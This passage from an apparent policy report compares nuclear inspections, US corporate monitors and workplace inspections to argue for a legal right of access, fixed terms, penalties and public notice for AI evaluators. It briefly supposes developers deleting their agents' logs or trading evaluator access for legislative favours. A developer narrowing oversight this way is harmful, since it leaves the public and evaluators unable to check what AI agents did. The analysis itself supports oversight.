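The board could object, publish its findings and refer Iran to the Security Council. But sanctions were already severe, so the threat of more was comparatively weak. Iran removed cameras after the 2022 censure, which fits the argument that findings that harm the inspected party lead it to cut oversight. The 2025 suspension is poor evidence for that argument, because Iran was responding to a war as well as to a finding. The inspections required by treaty outlasted the voluntary ones by more than four years, which suggests that a legal duty helps, although Iran also had other reasons to avoid an open breach.

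Unlike a state under inspection, a company cannot claim sovereignty, does not risk having its sites bombed after a critical report, and has less to fear from giving inspectors a map of its buildings. The most useful point of comparison is the loss of continuity. If a developer deletes its agents' logs, or never records them, an evaluator who gains full access six months later cannot reconstruct what the agents did. Any agreement that allows a pause in access should therefore require the developer to keep these records.

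### Corporate monitors in the United States

When the US Justice Department settles a criminal case against a company, it sometimes requires an independent monitor, usually a lawyer, to check for a few years that the company is reforming. The company pays the monitor but cannot dismiss them simply because it dislikes a report, and prosecutors can revive the case if the company breaks the settlement.

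The department itself narrowed this form of oversight. On 12 May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, the head of its Criminal Division, told prosecutors in a memorandum to impose monitors only where necessary and to limit the monitors' work to the risk of repeating the original misconduct. Prosecutors were to cap monitors' hourly rates, approve their budgets, and keep the cost proportionate to the offence and the size of the company. The division would also review every existing monitorship to decide whether to continue it. In March, the department had already released the mining company Glencore from its monitors before their three-year terms ended.

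Galeotti had good reasons for some of this. Monitors who bill by the hour have a reason to keep finding new things to examine, and a company has little power to refuse. A budget and a clear task can limit this without preventing the monitor from finding misconduct. Reviewing monitorships already under way is riskier, because a monitor who expects a review may avoid antagonising the company, and the company may delay reforms, hoping to be released early.

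The people most affected could do little when the Justice Department dropped or shortened monitorships. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, Boeing agreed in 2024 to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. A judge rejected that deal, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing the monitor. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute and let Boeing hire a compliance consultant instead. Victims' families objected, and the judge criticised the new agreement, but he concluded in November that he lacked the authority to stop it. Monitors' reports are usually confidential, so the public cannot easily tell what a shortened monitorship has missed. It is too early to know whether misconduct has increased because of these decisions.

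Monitors start work after a company has been caught, so they have a known offence to examine and specific reforms to check, while AI evaluators are often trying to find out whether there is a problem at all. The case is still relevant to any future law on AI audits because it shows that an overseer the company cannot remove may still lose its mandate when the government's priorities change.

### Testing the argument against the cases

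| | Did the inspected party control access? | Did the overseer need to return? | Was there no penalty for refusal? | Was the public unable to see the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1998 | In practice, though not in law | Yes | No; sanctions and force | No; inspectors reported openly |
| Iran, 2021–2025 | In practice; in law only for the voluntary measures | Yes | Partly; sanctions were already heavy | Mostly no; the IAEA described the gaps |
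| US monitors, 2025 | No; the settlement required access | Monitors may want future appointments | No; prosecution was possible | Largely yes |
| AI developers, December 2026 | Largely yes | Yes | Largely yes | Partly |

Oversight narrowed in all three historical cases, even though none of them met all four premises. Removing one or two premises would therefore not guarantee that oversight survives. The cases are known because oversight broke down, so they are a biased sample that can show how narrowing happens but not how often it does.

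The cases of Iraq and Iran suggest a correction to the argument that an inspected party decides how much access to give based on what inspectors might find. Both countries were also bargaining over sanctions and used access as something to trade. A developer could do the same, for example by offering evaluators more access if legislators drop an audit bill.

### A legal right of access

A law could give a public body, or an evaluator acting for it, the right to examine internal models and records without the developer's consent. The best evidence for such a right comes from workplace safety. California's safety agency chose at random which high-hazard workplaces to inspect. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared those workplaces with similar ones the agency had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent, with no detectable loss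 of jobs. Inspectors could also fine employers, so the study supports a right of access combined with penalties, not access alone.

If an employer refuses entry, American workplace inspectors can ask a court for a warrant, and they don't need to suspect a specific violation to get one. An AI law could likewise let a developer argue before a judge that a request would expose a model's weights. The developer could still protect a genuine secret, but the judge would decide whether its reason was good enough. A right of access would probably help less in AI than in workplace safety, at least until evaluation methods improve. A workplace inspector knows what to do about an unguarded saw, but an evaluator with perfect access may not know how to interpret a suspicious training log.

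### Fixed terms

If METR had a guaranteed three-year term at a developer, it could not lose access in the second year because of a harsh report in the first. The guarantee would have to include a rule on early removal. European Union law allows a company to dismiss its financial auditor only on proper grounds, which exclude disagreements about accounting treatment or audit procedures. A similar rule for AI would let a developer remove an evaluator for leaking secrets but not for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

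There is little direct evidence that fixed terms work. The Gujarat trial did not test the length of auditors' terms. Glencore's early release shows that a term offers little protection if a sympathetic authority can end it. An evaluator may also become cautious towards the end of a term if it wants another. A non-renewable term would avoid this, but the evaluator would have to leave just when it knows the company well.

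### Penalties for refusal

A fine may be too small to protect access. The House draft of June 2026 sets a maximum of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. In the invented example, a fine of that size would easily protect access if the finding would cost the developer $500 million, but not if it would cost $3 billion.

Under US drug law, the penalty for obstructing an inspection grows with what is at stake. Since 2012, the law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, limits or refuses an inspection, so the company cannot lawfully sell the drug. An AI equivalent would prevent a developer from releasing a model, or expanding its internal use, until the developer either gave evaluators access or persuaded a neutral body that its refusal was justified. Without the neutral body, an evaluator could hold up a release with an unreasonable request.

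The evidence that penalties work is mixed. Iraq gave more access after the travel ban and threats of force, then withdrew it within months. The Californian study is more encouraging, but workplace fines are routine and employers know in advance what will bring one. Predictable, consistently applied penalties are likely to work better than very large ones that governments hesitate to use.

### Public notice of cuts

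A notice rule would require a developer to announce within days that it had reduced an evaluator's scope, access, staff or time. The notice would state the original terms, the change, who decided it and why, and when the developer would reconsider it. The evaluator could add a response, and the developer could describe any secret details by their general type. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers be transparent about access limits and redactions, according to Reuters, so at least one evaluator already wants part of this rule.

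Publicly traded American companies do something similar when they change financial auditors. They must report the change within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the old auditor. The old auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Share prices have tended to fall when an auditor resigns, so investors seem to use this information. A comparable procedure would have made the dispute between Meinke and Chen much easier to judge, because both would have had to respond to the same written description of the change.

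A rule requiring notice does little to protect oversight if a company or government can ignore it. The US president must give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving that notice. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate them, partly because the president could then have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later.

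A notice rule could also encourage developers to promise very little at the start so they never have to announce a cut. A required minimum scope would prevent this, and developers could use the notice to compare the new terms with both that minimum and the original agreement. Developers could still act quickly in an emergency, as Anthropic did when it halted outside cyber tests in July 2026, and publish a short notice afterwards.
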